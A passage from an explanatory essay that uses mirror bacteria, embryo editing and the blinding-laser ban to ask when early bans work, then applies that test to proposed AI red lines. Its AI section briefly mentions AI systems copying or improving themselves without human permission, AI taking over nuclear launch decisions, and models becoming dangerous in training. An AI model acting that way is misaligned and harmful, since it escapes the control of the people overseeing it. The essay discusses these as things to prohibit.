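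### The fear for useful research

Hardly anyone in this debate argues for making mirror bacteria soon. The objections mostly concern how far the restrictions should reach, and how early.

One dispute is over whether to make a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Others want one because it could make mirror drugs much easier to produce. Such drugs may last longer in the body and provoke a weaker immune response. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell.

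The evidence for the danger is also incomplete. Simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but scientists are less sure that immune systems would fail to detect them. Some of the sugars that help immune systems recognise invaders vary in handedness even in ordinary organisms. Fady's organisation has proposed experiments on this question that would not bring anyone closer to making mirror life. This is a useful way around the usual problem with early bans, which can stop people from learning whether the bans are needed.

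Some scientists who make mirror molecules consider restrictions on basic research premature. They point out that nobody can yet build an ordinary living cell from its parts, and propose treating that achievement as a checkpoint. They argue that a mirror cell would be much harder to build, so there would still be time to write rules after that. In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John Evans and four colleagues likewise propose decision points along the way instead of a ban.

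Kalra and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much time would pass between the checkpoint and the danger, which is unknown.

A ban on the final step, making mirror bacteria, seems clearly right, because people lose very little by not making them and the possible harm is enormous and irreversible. The case for restricting components is weaker, because some are useful and their connection to the danger is less direct. Checkpoints make more sense for components, provided that someone has the authority to stop the work at each one.

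### Four conditions for an early ban

These norms had some of the same advantages as the 1974 moratorium. People could recognise the forbidden act, few actors could carry it out, little money depended on it, and there was another way to get most of the benefits. The three cases met these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Edited embryos | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
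| Recognisable act | Mostly, though many lasers have several uses | Yes, starting a pregnancy | Yes for a living cell, disputed for its components |
| Few actors | About eight countries doing research | No, many laboratories and clinics | A few laboratories, for now |
| Little money at stake | Mostly, though one product was near full production | Yes in 2015, less so by 2025 | Yes, nearly $4 million in known US grants |
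| Acceptable substitute | Other weapons | Embryo testing, for most couples | Chemical production of mirror molecules |

He Jiankui's breach suggests that the number of actors is especially important. If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking a norm in a given year, the chance that at least one breaks it that year is about 8 percent with eight actors and over 99 percent with 500. The actor who goes ahead will also tend to be the one who most underestimates the danger, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

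The other conditions did not stop He Jiankui, even though he had little obvious commercial need to act and a safe substitute was available. But the act was clear-cut, which helped afterwards. Nobody had to calculate whether he had crossed a threshold, as METR later did with Anthropic's research speed, and a court could punish him.

That kind of recovery is acceptable for embryo editing, where one breach harms a few people terribly but doesn't make the next breach inevitable. It isn't enough for mirror bacteria, because a single release might cause the harm the norm is meant to prevent. A norm against them has to work the first time, so it needs to restrict who can attempt the work as well as punish violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* lists the two American grants in the table, both from 2019. Researchers can easily give up the goal while funding is this small, but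 funding may grow. The US National Academies' 2026 report on synthetic cells, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells*, includes a hypothetical mirror microbe for storing carbon among its case studies. A convincing commercial case for such a microbe would make the ban harder to defend.

### Red lines for AI

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is something no developer or user may do, or no AI system may be able to do, whatever the benefits. The proposed examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. That same week, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

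Nuclear launch decisions fit the four conditions best. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, handing the decision to an AI system would be a recognisable act, no large industry depends on doing so, and people can keep making the decision themselves. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, compliance would be difficult to verify, and a handover could become harder to recognise over time. For example, an AI system that decides which warnings a president sees may shape the decision without formally making it.

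Campaigners against autonomous weapons have compared them to blinding lasers. A 2015 open letter from AI researchers cited the laser ban as a precedent for prohibiting offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The comparison is weak on most of the conditions because many countries can build autonomous weapons, armies value them highly, and human control over them is a matter of degree. Members of the treaty that contains the laser protocol began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 but had not agreed on a protocol for them by the end of 2025.

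Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is closer to implanting an edited embryo, because it is a single, easily recognised act that cannot be undone. Companies also have a partial substitute, which is to sell access without releasing the weights. But many developers already publish weights, and some have built businesses on it, so a general ban would come after the practice it governs. A ban limited to models that could help someone make a biological weapon might still come before the practice, but it would need the kind of test that Anthropic found so hard to interpret.

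Many other red lines have this problem because they forbid an ability instead of an act. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Companies now use AI to write much of the code for its successors, and people approve the work. Whether this approaches the line depends on how closely they check it. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research is far weaker, but staff can tell whether they are following it.

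The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. These conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 embryo summit and raise the same question of who would decide that they had been met. The forbidden act is also harder to identify, because a company may not know what a training run will produce until after it has started, whereas a doctor knows when a pregnancy involves an edited embryo.

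Gérard Escher recommended a few clear, narrow red lines for mirror biology over broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Escher advises GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science. His argument also applies to AI, where it would mean starting with bans on acts such as handing a nuclear launch decision to a model. Such bans would leave out most of what worries AI researchers, including a model that becomes dangerous during training without anyone intending it.
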